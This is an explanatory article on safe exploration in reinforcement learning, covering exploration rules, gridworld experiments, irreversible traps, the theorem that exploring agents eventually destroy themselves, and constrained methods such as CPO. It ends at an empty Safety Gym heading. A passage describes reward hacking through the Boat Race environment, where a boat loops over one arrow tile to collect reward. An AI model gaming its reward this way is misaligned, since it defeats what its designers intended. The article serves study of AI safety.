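# Safe exploration: how learning agents can try new actions when mistakes have real consequences

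## Why learning agents explore, and the problem named in 2016

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine that learns by trial and error can try new actions without doing unacceptable harm while it learns. It arises in reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The agent finds out what an action does by taking it, not from a list of correct answers, and some actions do damage. Engineers had worked on the problem for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

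"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, such as where it stands, which floors are dirty, and how full its bucket is. An action is one thing it can do next, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. After each action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, perhaps one point for each patch of floor it has cleaned. Its policy is the rule, in practice a trained model, that picks the next action given the state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, here one evening's cleaning, and the learning algorithm uses the rewards from that evening to adjust the policy before the next. The aim is to maximize total reward over the rollout, so an action that earns nothing now can still be right if it leads to more reward later.

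An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far can get stuck with a poor one. McGill University's lecture slides *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026) give an example with two actions. The steady action always yields a reward of 8. The gamble yields 100 with probability 0.12 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.12 × 100 = 12. Suppose the agent tries each action once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.88, its one try of the gamble yields nothing. Its estimates are then 8 and 0, so it takes the steady action every time and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Trying the gamble ten times first would make this mistake less likely, but the chance that all ten tries yield nothing is still more than one in four.

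The agent therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best given what it knows, or whose results are uncertain, and learning from them.

### Two exploration rules

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and picks at random among all available actions with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the agent in the lecture example currently prefers the steady action, it will gamble on about one step in twenty. Over 1,000 steps, it will gamble about 50 times and receive about six rewards of 100, which is usually enough to raise the gamble's estimated value above 8 and change the agent's preference.

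Other rules rely on optimism. The agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough gives the highest possible reward, then takes whichever action looks best. In the lecture example, the agent would value the gamble at 100 until it had tried it a set number of times, and then at the average reward it had observed. R-max, an algorithm that Amodei and colleagues mention as a common choice, works this way.

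Neither epsilon-greedy exploration nor optimism includes a term for danger. Suppose an agent is on a grid beside a sheer drop, and one of its four possible moves goes over the edge. Under epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1, the random draw selects that move with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5%, on every step the agent spends there. Over 40 such steps, the chance of at least one fall is about 64%. The 2.5% doesn't shrink once the agent has learned that falling is bad, because the random draw doesn't depend on what it has learned. Optimism is worse at the start. It rates an untried step over the edge as the best available move, so the agent chooses it deliberately. Unless the agent can generalize from one cell to the next, it will do the same from every other cell along the drop.

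More sophisticated exploration could do even more harm than random exploration, according to Amodei and colleagues. Random moves largely cancel out, so the agent stays close to where it started. Methods that explore coherently hold to one course over many steps so that the agent can reach distant parts of its world, but this can also take it to distant hazards. A helicopter whose controller occasionally makes random moves will wobble, whereas one that spends a whole flight testing low, fast turns may well hit something. The 2016 paper offers no experiment on this point and claims only a potential for harm, but the mechanism is clear.

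### The 2016 problem statement

Amodei and colleagues define safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This definition allows small mishaps when the value of what the agent learns outweighs the harm. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, even if it leaves a few floors streaky, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

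The problem looks tractable because an agent can often foresee danger without experiencing it. In the paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer. An epsilon-greedy agent would choose between them at random when exploring, and an optimistic agent that had tried neither would rate them equally.

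In practice, engineers often avoid the problem by writing the safeguard in by hand. They might program a robot helicopter so that a fixed collision-avoidance routine overrides the learned policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This routine is a simple shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. The approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubt that it extends to an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where the possible failures are too many to list. Their objection concerns failures that designers didn't anticipate, so it gives no reason to distrust the helicopter's override.

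The paper then sets out six general routes for research:

- Replace average total reward, as the thing the agent maximizes, with a criterion that gives more weight to rare disasters, such as the worst case or the variance of the outcome.
- Train the agent on an expert's demonstrations, so that it needs little exploration of its own and can keep what remains close to the expert's behavior.
- Move as much exploration as possible into a simulator, where the agent can learn about danger before acting more conservatively in the real world.
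- Let the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, as with a quadcopter flying high enough for a person to rescue it.
- Take a policy that people already trust, together with a model of the environment, and permit only those actions from which the trusted policy could recover.
- Have a human check potentially unsafe actions before the agent takes them.

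Five of these bring in knowledge from outside the agent's own trials, whether from an expert, a simulator, a map of safe territory, a trusted policy or a person. Changing the criterion does not, so an agent that has never met a disaster has little basis for estimating how likely one is. Amodei and colleagues point out a different problem with human checking. The agent may explore too often or too fast for people to keep up, so it must already be good at judging which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

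### Island Navigation

The 2016 paper also asked for a set of toy environments in which a careless agent would come to harm but a clever one could foresee the danger. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, provided such a set. In its safe-exploration task, Island Navigation, a robot starts on a small island and has to walk to a goal cell. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes the island as a grid of 8 by 6 cells. The robot is not waterproof, so if it enters a water cell it breaks and the rollout ends.

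The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and a rollout lasts at most 100 steps. It also receives a safety signal c(s), which gives the distance from its current state s to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The agent is meant to maximize reward while keeping c(s) > 0 in every state it visits, "even during learning". This is stricter than the 2016 definition because, from the first rollout, the agent must never enter water, however much it would learn by doing so.

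The signal makes this feasible because one step can change the distance to water by at most one, so every move is safe from any cell where c(s) is 2 or more. The agent needs to work out which direction the water is in only when c(s) is 1.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and reduced the random share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. Both algorithms eventually learned to walk to the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the safety signal.

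Anyone who inspected only the finished policies would have judged both agents safe. Safe exploration concerns safety during training, but for a long time research concentrated on safety afterwards. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observed that much recent work produced a policy that was safe once training had ended, while safety during training remained an open problem. Later researchers tend to measure both. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, count the violations that accumulate over training as well as those expected from the final policy, and they note that a deep learning agent with no prior information will probably commit some violations during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety Gymnasium, an expanded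 successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, as a test of whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training.

Penalizing the agent for each fall is not enough, because the agent can become too cautious. Mani and colleagues made four versions of Island Navigation with different starts, goals and shorelines, and picked one at random for each rollout so that the agent could not memorize a route. They penalized the agent for entering the water. An agent that could not observe its distance from the water fell in a few times early on, came to rate almost every cell as dangerous, and then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. It avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. When the researchers added this distance to the agent's observations, it distinguished risky cells from safe ones, explored more of the island and learned to finish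 the task.

Prior knowledge can also come from text. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of Island Navigation to four large language models without training them on the task or telling them the goal or the danger. The models' average scores ranged from 43.7 to 46.0 points. The researchers roughly estimate the best possible score at 45, which suggests that the models rarely fell into the water. However, the original gridworlds have been public since 2017, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. Safe behavior also doesn't prove that a model understood the danger, since one of the same models behaved safely in a different gridworld only because it had misread the map.

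### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is easy to confuse with unsafe exploration because both can lead an agent to do harm in pursuit of reward. Leike and colleagues separate the two formally. Each of their environments has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the designers want. R and R* are identical in Island Navigation but differ in Boat Race, another of their environments. In Boat Race, R gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while R* measures progress around the track. A boat that moves back and forth over one arrow collects as much reward as a boat that completes laps.

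More knowledge would solve the exploration problem but not the problem of a wrong objective. An agent with a perfect map of the island would walk to the goal and stay out of the water, because that earns the most reward. Even a perfect understanding of Boat Race, however, would give an agent no reason to sail a lap. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with unlimited data, from safe exploration, where the objective is correct and the harm comes from deciding with too little data.

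Leike and colleagues infer that problems with a wrong objective deserve higher priority, because an agent already has an incentive to overcome problems that arise when the objective is right. That holds for the finished policy, but the incentive doesn't prevent mistakes during learning. A2C and Rainbow went into the water more than 100 times while learning to avoid it.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior alone whether its reward function is flawed or it has explored too little. When Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on Island Navigation, the models learned to head straight for the water. They appear to have mistaken water for the goal, since entering either ends the rollout. Drowning quickly also incurred fewer step penalties than a long, fruitless walk, so training reinforced the error. The reward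 function was sound, and reaching the goal would have earned far more reward, but the models had not discovered this. An observer could still mistake their behavior for reward hacking. A model with 14 billion parameters did find the goal in one training run, but not reliably across runs.

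## Why a mistake is free in a simulator and costly in the world

A2C and Rainbow sent their simulated robot into the water more than 100 times on Island Navigation, but the falls used up only computing time. After each one, the program put the robot back on its starting cell and continued training. With a physical robot, the first fall would have ended the experiment unless a spare was available. Mistakes in a simulator do little harm because it provides resets, containment, as many trials as the computing budget allows, and a complete record of what happened. A live setting may lack any of these, and each absence causes a different kind of harm.

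### What a simulator provides

Resetting a simulator takes one line of code, but in a robotics laboratory a person has to do it by hand, for example by putting a block back on the table. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which proposes benchmarks for agents that learn with little supervision, reports that resets usually come every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of activity. It estimates that a person could reasonably step in only every few hours or days, so the agent would have to undo its own mistakes for 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps at a time. If it knocks the block out of the arm's reach, the remaining steps teach it nothing about blocks. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), many algorithms fail to avoid such states on physical machines, so people have to reset the robot between trials.

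*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how much irreversibility matters. It covers eight families of simulated manipulation tasks and has a setting, ρ, that runs from 0 to 1. Raising ρ makes irreversible states more widespread and more severe. Even the learning methods built to work without resets collapsed as ρ increased, because the agents got permanently stuck. Learning without resets seems workable only where the agent can undo most of its actions.

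Mistakes in a simulator are contained, meaning they affect nothing outside the program. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets, which may flail at random early in training and hit someone working nearby. A barrier around the arm or a switch that stops it when a person comes close solves this, but OpenAI points out that such simple measures won't always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions. For a software agent, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) serves as the barrier, but some sandboxes have turned out to be connected to real systems. Without containment, mistakes can also harm people who never agreed to take part in a trial.

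A learner needs many trials to tell bad luck from a bad action. Leike and colleagues gave each algorithm a million steps. A physical robot taking one step per second, day and night, would need more than eleven days to do the same, assuming nothing wore out, whereas a simulator can run many copies at once. An agent with few trials may give up too early on a good gamble. It may also judge a dangerous action safe, since such an action may well go smoothly the first ten times.

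Logging is the least obvious of the four. A simulator stores the complete state of its world, so engineers can count every unsafe event, return to the moment before an accident, and rerun the situation 10,000 times to estimate how likely the accident was. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that in the real world one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not its probability. At most, someone may also notice a close call. A delivery route with a 1% chance of disaster per trip will, more often than not, have no disasters in its first 50 trips, so its record will look the same as that of a route with no risk.

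Live records can also be incomplete. After a drug goes on sale, its makers learn of some side effects through voluntary reports from doctors and patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance warns against using the rate of such reports to judge how common a side effect is.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers commonly do all the exploring in a simulator and send only the finished policy into the world. This often works, but the simulator differs from the world, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes these differences to the abstractions and approximations that make up a simulation. For example, a simulated office floor might have the same friction everywhere, while the real one has a wet patch by the sink. Training can make the problem worse, because reinforcement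 learning strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, including moves that work only because the simulator is wrong.

The survey lists several remedies. In domain randomization, engineers vary the simulator's properties, such as friction, mass or lighting, between rollouts so that the policy can't depend on any single value. Real-to-sim transfer uses real-world measurements to correct the simulator. Engineers can also simplify the states and actions until they look much the same in both settings, or train on a mixture of simulated and real data. Many projects have used these techniques to close the gap in walking, navigation and manipulation, but the survey still counts it among the most pressing problems in robotics.

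These successes mostly concern whether the robot can do its task, and rare dangers are harder to cover. Two of the remedies need data that someone has to collect by acting in the real world. Domain randomization doesn't, but it varies only what its designers thought to vary. If nobody modeled the electrical outlet in the cleaning robot's office, sticking a wet mop in the outlet is harmless in every randomized version of that office, so the robot can't learn about the danger no matter how many rollouts it runs.

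Amodei and colleagues conclude that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator perfectly captures many complex situations. "Always" may be too strong for a narrow task with well-measured physics, where a policy trained in a simulator can sometimes work in the real world without further learning. Even then, its first hour in service is a trial, because nobody has yet observed how it performs outside the simulator.

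### What small risks add up to

In the earlier example, the agent beside the sheer drop has a 0.025 probability of stepping over the edge at each step when ε is 0.1. Its chance of surviving 100 steps there is 0.975^100, or about 0.08, so about 92% of runs end in a fall. In a simulator, 1,000 such runs produce about 920 recorded falls, which are good training data. A single real robot will most likely fall once and then produce no more data.

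Lowering ε helps the agent survive longer. At 0.01, about 22% of runs end within 100 steps and 92% within 1,000. Engineers often shrink ε during training, and the agent's chance of survival then depends on how fast ε shrinks. If ε is 1/t at step t and the agent stays beside the drop, it would keep making random draws for as long as it survived, but about 92% of runs end by step 10,000 and every run ends eventually. If ε is 1/t² instead, about 64% of runs never end, but only because the agent makes fewer than two random draws on average, however long it runs. Near a permanent hazard, no schedule for ε lets this agent explore indefinitely and have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

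The usual theoretical standard can hide this. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a good reference policy, and typically require the average regret per step to go to zero. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent can meet this standard while making any number of serious mistakes, provided they become rare enough. They instead require the total probability of catastrophe, beyond the reference policy's own risk, to go to zero. The 1/t agent fails that test because its total risk climbs to certainty even as its risk at each step shrinks toward zero.

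An agent trained with resets can also learn the wrong lesson. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% risk that a passer-by will wreck the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The average reward per trip is about 89 points for the direct route and 80 for the safe one, so an agent that gets a fresh robot for every simulated trip will learn to go through the crowd. A robot that can't be replaced has a 63% chance of being wrecked within 100 trips on that route. Its expected total over those trips is about 5,650 points, compared with 8,000 on the safe route.

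An average over many runs can mislead even when nothing gets destroyed. In another of their examples, a player bets everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average over all players grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so nearly everyone's money shrinks toward zero while a few lucky players raise the average. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned a less risky policy for this game that still lost money.

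### The rule of three

If risks this small matter, a test record with no failures has to be very long before it is good evidence of safety. Surgeons met the same problem when they began to report new operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple formula. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

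If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. So after 3,000 trials with no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If it were any higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million live actions. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure are too few to establish that.

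In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 275 million comes from dividing 3 by the target rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating reliability by test driving would take millions, if not billions, of miles, and that the industry would need other methods.

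Three million clean rollouts in a simulator would bring the limit down to one in a million, but only for the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that destroys one robot in 1,000, no number of rollouts will reveal it. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the robot will be used. If only 300 of the 3,000 trials took place in rain, the limit for rain is one in 100. Each time a learning agent updates, it has a new policy, and the old policy's clean record applies to the new one only as far as someone can show that the update didn't change the relevant behavior.

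### Traps and reversibility

The robot destroyed in the crowd and the block beyond the arm's reach are both traps, states from which the agent or the world cannot return to where it was. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning theory assume that there are no traps, an assumption usually called ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an environment as ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty by following some policy. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its starting point.

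Theorists have a good reason for assuming it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two untried actions and no way to tell them apart. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). For any rule the agent follows, there is some version of the world in which it has at least an even chance of ending up in Hell. No algorithm can therefore guarantee high reward without some further assumption.

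Assuming ergodicity or periodic resets removes the problem, since neither outcome then lasts forever. Another common approach judges the agent only on how well it does from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues consider all three approaches unsuitable where errors are irreparable, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterward.

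Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to remain able to return to its home state. The agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over how the world might work. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent, there is a return policy that gets it home with probability at least δ, averaged over that belief and over possible recall times. For a helicopter with δ set to 0.98, this means at least a 98% chance of landing safely when the experiment ends.

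The definition requires a single return policy that works across the agent's uncertainty, because an agent can be sure that a way back exists without knowing which way it is. Suppose the agent is sure it can return from state B, but considers it equally likely that the route runs through U or through L. If it chooses the wrong one, the mistake may be fatal. Designers also can't just list the safe states, because a move that is harmless when the agent alternates it with another may be ruinous when the agent repeats it.

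Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it also rules out some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in any crater. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 time steps.

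| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| none (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety and learning therefore don't always conflict, since an agent that can't move can't keep exploring. Among the constrained rovers, though, those with looser limits learned more, and a 100% guarantee was impossible on this terrain.

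The method depends heavily on the rover's initial information, here a height map accurate to about a quarter of a meter. It also protects only what the definition of safety covers. A cleaning robot could ruin a carpet and still get home with probability 1, unless its designers had included the carpet's condition in the description of the home state.

### The Cohen, Catt and Hutter theorem

A cleverer exploration rule might be expected to get around traps without outside knowledge. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that, for a broad class of agents, it cannot. The performance they ask for is quite modest. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its policy eventually becomes as good as any other from its current position:

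V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy π, and V*(h) is the best value still achievable. Value means expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. Because the comparison starts from h, an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as it can from there.

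The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a point in the true environment where its value approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, the probability is 1 that the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible as long as the agent keeps returning to recognizable situations in which following some computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability greater than some fixed q.

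The first half of the proof shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent takes a particular action, such as stepping onto an old bridge, 50 times and then never again. Now imagine a second world, identical to the true one except that the 51st step onto the bridge brings maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate this world's probabilities too, and the agent's experience would be the same in both worlds because it never takes that step. In the second world it would repeatedly pass up a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the value it gets short of 1. The gap would never close, which contradicts the claim that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The same argument works for any number in place of 50, and induction extends it from single actions to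 sequences of any length.

If destruction stays accessible, the agent carries out the dangerous sequence infinitely often. Each attempt destroys it with probability greater than q, so its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

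They also ran approximations of three such agents on a 10 by 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. All three explored until they fell into a trap.

The theorem concerns the infinite limit and gives no time frame, so an agent with a small q and a short working life might reach the end of it undamaged. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, which also covers some good outcomes. If someone built a fence along the cliff, the agent could no longer fall, but few people would call it incapacitated.

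More importantly, the theorem covers only agents that rule out no computable world in advance and guarantee eventual optimality in all of them. An agent with prior knowledge need not meet both conditions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses at each step between an action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a second action that gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it at the start is still worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the steady reward, so the agent stops exploring for good.

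Such an agent may miss large rewards, and it is only as safe as its beliefs. If it initially expected jumping off a cliff to be rewarding, it would jump. The theorem does not show how good the initial beliefs must be or where they should come from. Cohen and colleagues point to childhood as a model. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

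One of the paper's authors concludes in a blog post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." That goes further than the proof, which applies only to exploration thorough enough to guarantee optimality in every computable world. Amodei and colleagues' definition of safe exploration does not require that guarantee. The theorem also leaves room for a mentor, a trusted person or system that explores on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, and proved that in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They do not claim that Mentee is safe overall, because when it acts on its own it could still misjudge an unfamiliar action as a good one and end up in a trap.

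## Constrained reinforcement learning

Most engineers who work on safe exploration let an agent take some risk but limit the total, rather than requiring proof that it will never fall into a trap. To do this, they give it a second signal besides reward, called the cost, which counts unsafe events. The cleaning robot might receive one point of cost each time it bumps into somebody.

A constrained Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice in which the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit:

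maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its average total reward per rollout, J_c(π) is its average total cost per rollout, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Some versions give later rewards and costs less weight, and an agent can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The risky one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the safe one has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and the average cost per choice must not exceed 0.2. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its average cost is p. Reward grows with p, so the best policy takes the risky action 20% of the time, the most the limit allows, and its average reward is 6.8.

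This policy satisfies the constraint, but one choice in five is still unsafe, or about 200 in every 1,000. That may be fine if the cost represents scuffed skirting boards, but not if it represents broken bones.

### Why a limit is easier to set than a penalty

The obvious alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. In the example, a penalty of w makes the risky action worth 10 − w. If w is below 4, the agent always takes the risk, and if w is above 4, it never does. At exactly 4, any mixture of the two actions is equally good, so no value of w makes the 20% policy the agent's single best choice.

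Larger tasks can be almost as sensitive to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

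OpenAI explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine before training, they can't tell how often the trained car will crash, and reckless driving is profitable if trips pay well enough. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

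Finding a good penalty by trial and error is also slow, because each guess takes a full training run. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, because anyone can see that a developer has relaxed a safety requirement if the stated limit goes up, whereas a lower penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for preferences that aren't requirements, and they concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data.

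Somebody still has to write the cost function, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgments, as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but a cost function, like a simulator, covers only the dangers that people thought to include.

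Ray and colleagues also reject reversibility, the criterion Moldovan and Abbeel used for the Mars rover, as a general definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot that glues two parts together as instructed does something irreversible but harmless.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a constrained problem keeps the penalty but lets the algorithm set it. The penalty becomes a price on cost, written λ, and the agent tries to maximize

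L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

while the algorithm moves λ in response to what the agent does. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. The algorithm replaces λ with λ + α(J_c(π) − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α controls how fast the price moves.

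The multiplier λ therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. In the two-action example, L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2), and reward and cost balance at λ = 4. Each unit of allowed cost is then worth 4 units of reward, so raising the limit by 0.01 would let the agent gain another 0.04.

Updating λ toward that value can make the agent switch between extremes. Let λ start at 0 and α be 1.5, and suppose the agent always switches fully to whichever action is better at the current λ. It takes the risky action every time for four rounds, while λ climbs from 0 to 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. The safe action is then better, so the agent uses it for three rounds, and λ falls to 3.9, which is low enough to make the risky action better again. From then on, one round of only risky actions alternates with four rounds of only safe ones. The agent takes the risky action 20%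 of the time in the long run, as it should, but it never adopts a policy that takes it 20% of the time. Every fifth policy it runs takes the risky action five times as often as the constraint allows.

A smaller step size reduces the swings in the penalty but makes the early rounds worse. With α at 0.15, the agent takes the risk in each of its first 34 rounds.

The weakness is real, although a neural network usually changes more gradually than this imaginary agent. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier algorithms of this type guarantee only that the average of all the policies is safe, so the agent could be fully unsafe in, say, half of its rollouts. With the paper's own algorithm, for any fixed margin, the share of rollouts whose policy exceeds the limit by more than that margin shrinks to zero, but the algorithm still doesn't guarantee safety in every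 rollout.

An obvious remedy is to start with a high penalty weight. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 on their simplest robot, the agent stayed within the limit but could lose much of its reward. They also doubt that this is enough in general, because the weight comes down again and the agent may then learn something new. Their four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its unsafe behavior then increased faster than the penalty weight could adjust.

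### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, and not only the last one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, works out a new price at each update instead of nudging the old one. An update goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy and collects a batch of rollouts.
2. From these, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
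3. It looks for the change that increases reward most, among those that keep estimated cost within d and keep the new policy within a distance δ of the old one.
4. It checks the proposed change against the collected data and shortens the step if the estimated cost is too high.
5. If no policy within reach satisfies the limit, it ignores reward and moves in the direction that cuts cost fastest.

The distance rule matters because all the data come from the old policy and become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. Researchers call the set of policies within the allowed distance a trust region.

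Suppose, for simplicity, that the region lets the agent in the two-action example change p by at most 0.05 at a time. If p starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.15 and then to 0.2, where it stops, and every policy stays within the limit. If p starts at 0.5, it can fall by only 0.05 at a time, so the first six policies exceed the limit. CPO can therefore keep the agent within the limit throughout training only if the starting policy is already within it.

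Even then the promise is approximate. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's cost relative to the step before, and ε is the largest amount by which the new policy's choices shift expected cost in any single state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the formula rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07. The theorem gives a reason to take small steps, but a designer could rarely use it to certify a robot.

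In the 2017 experiments, CPO did much better than its worst case, holding cost close to the limit on simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered apples among bombs. The method that adjusts the penalty on cost during training often overshot or undershot the limit. In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the agent's cost.

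### Safety Gym, 2019

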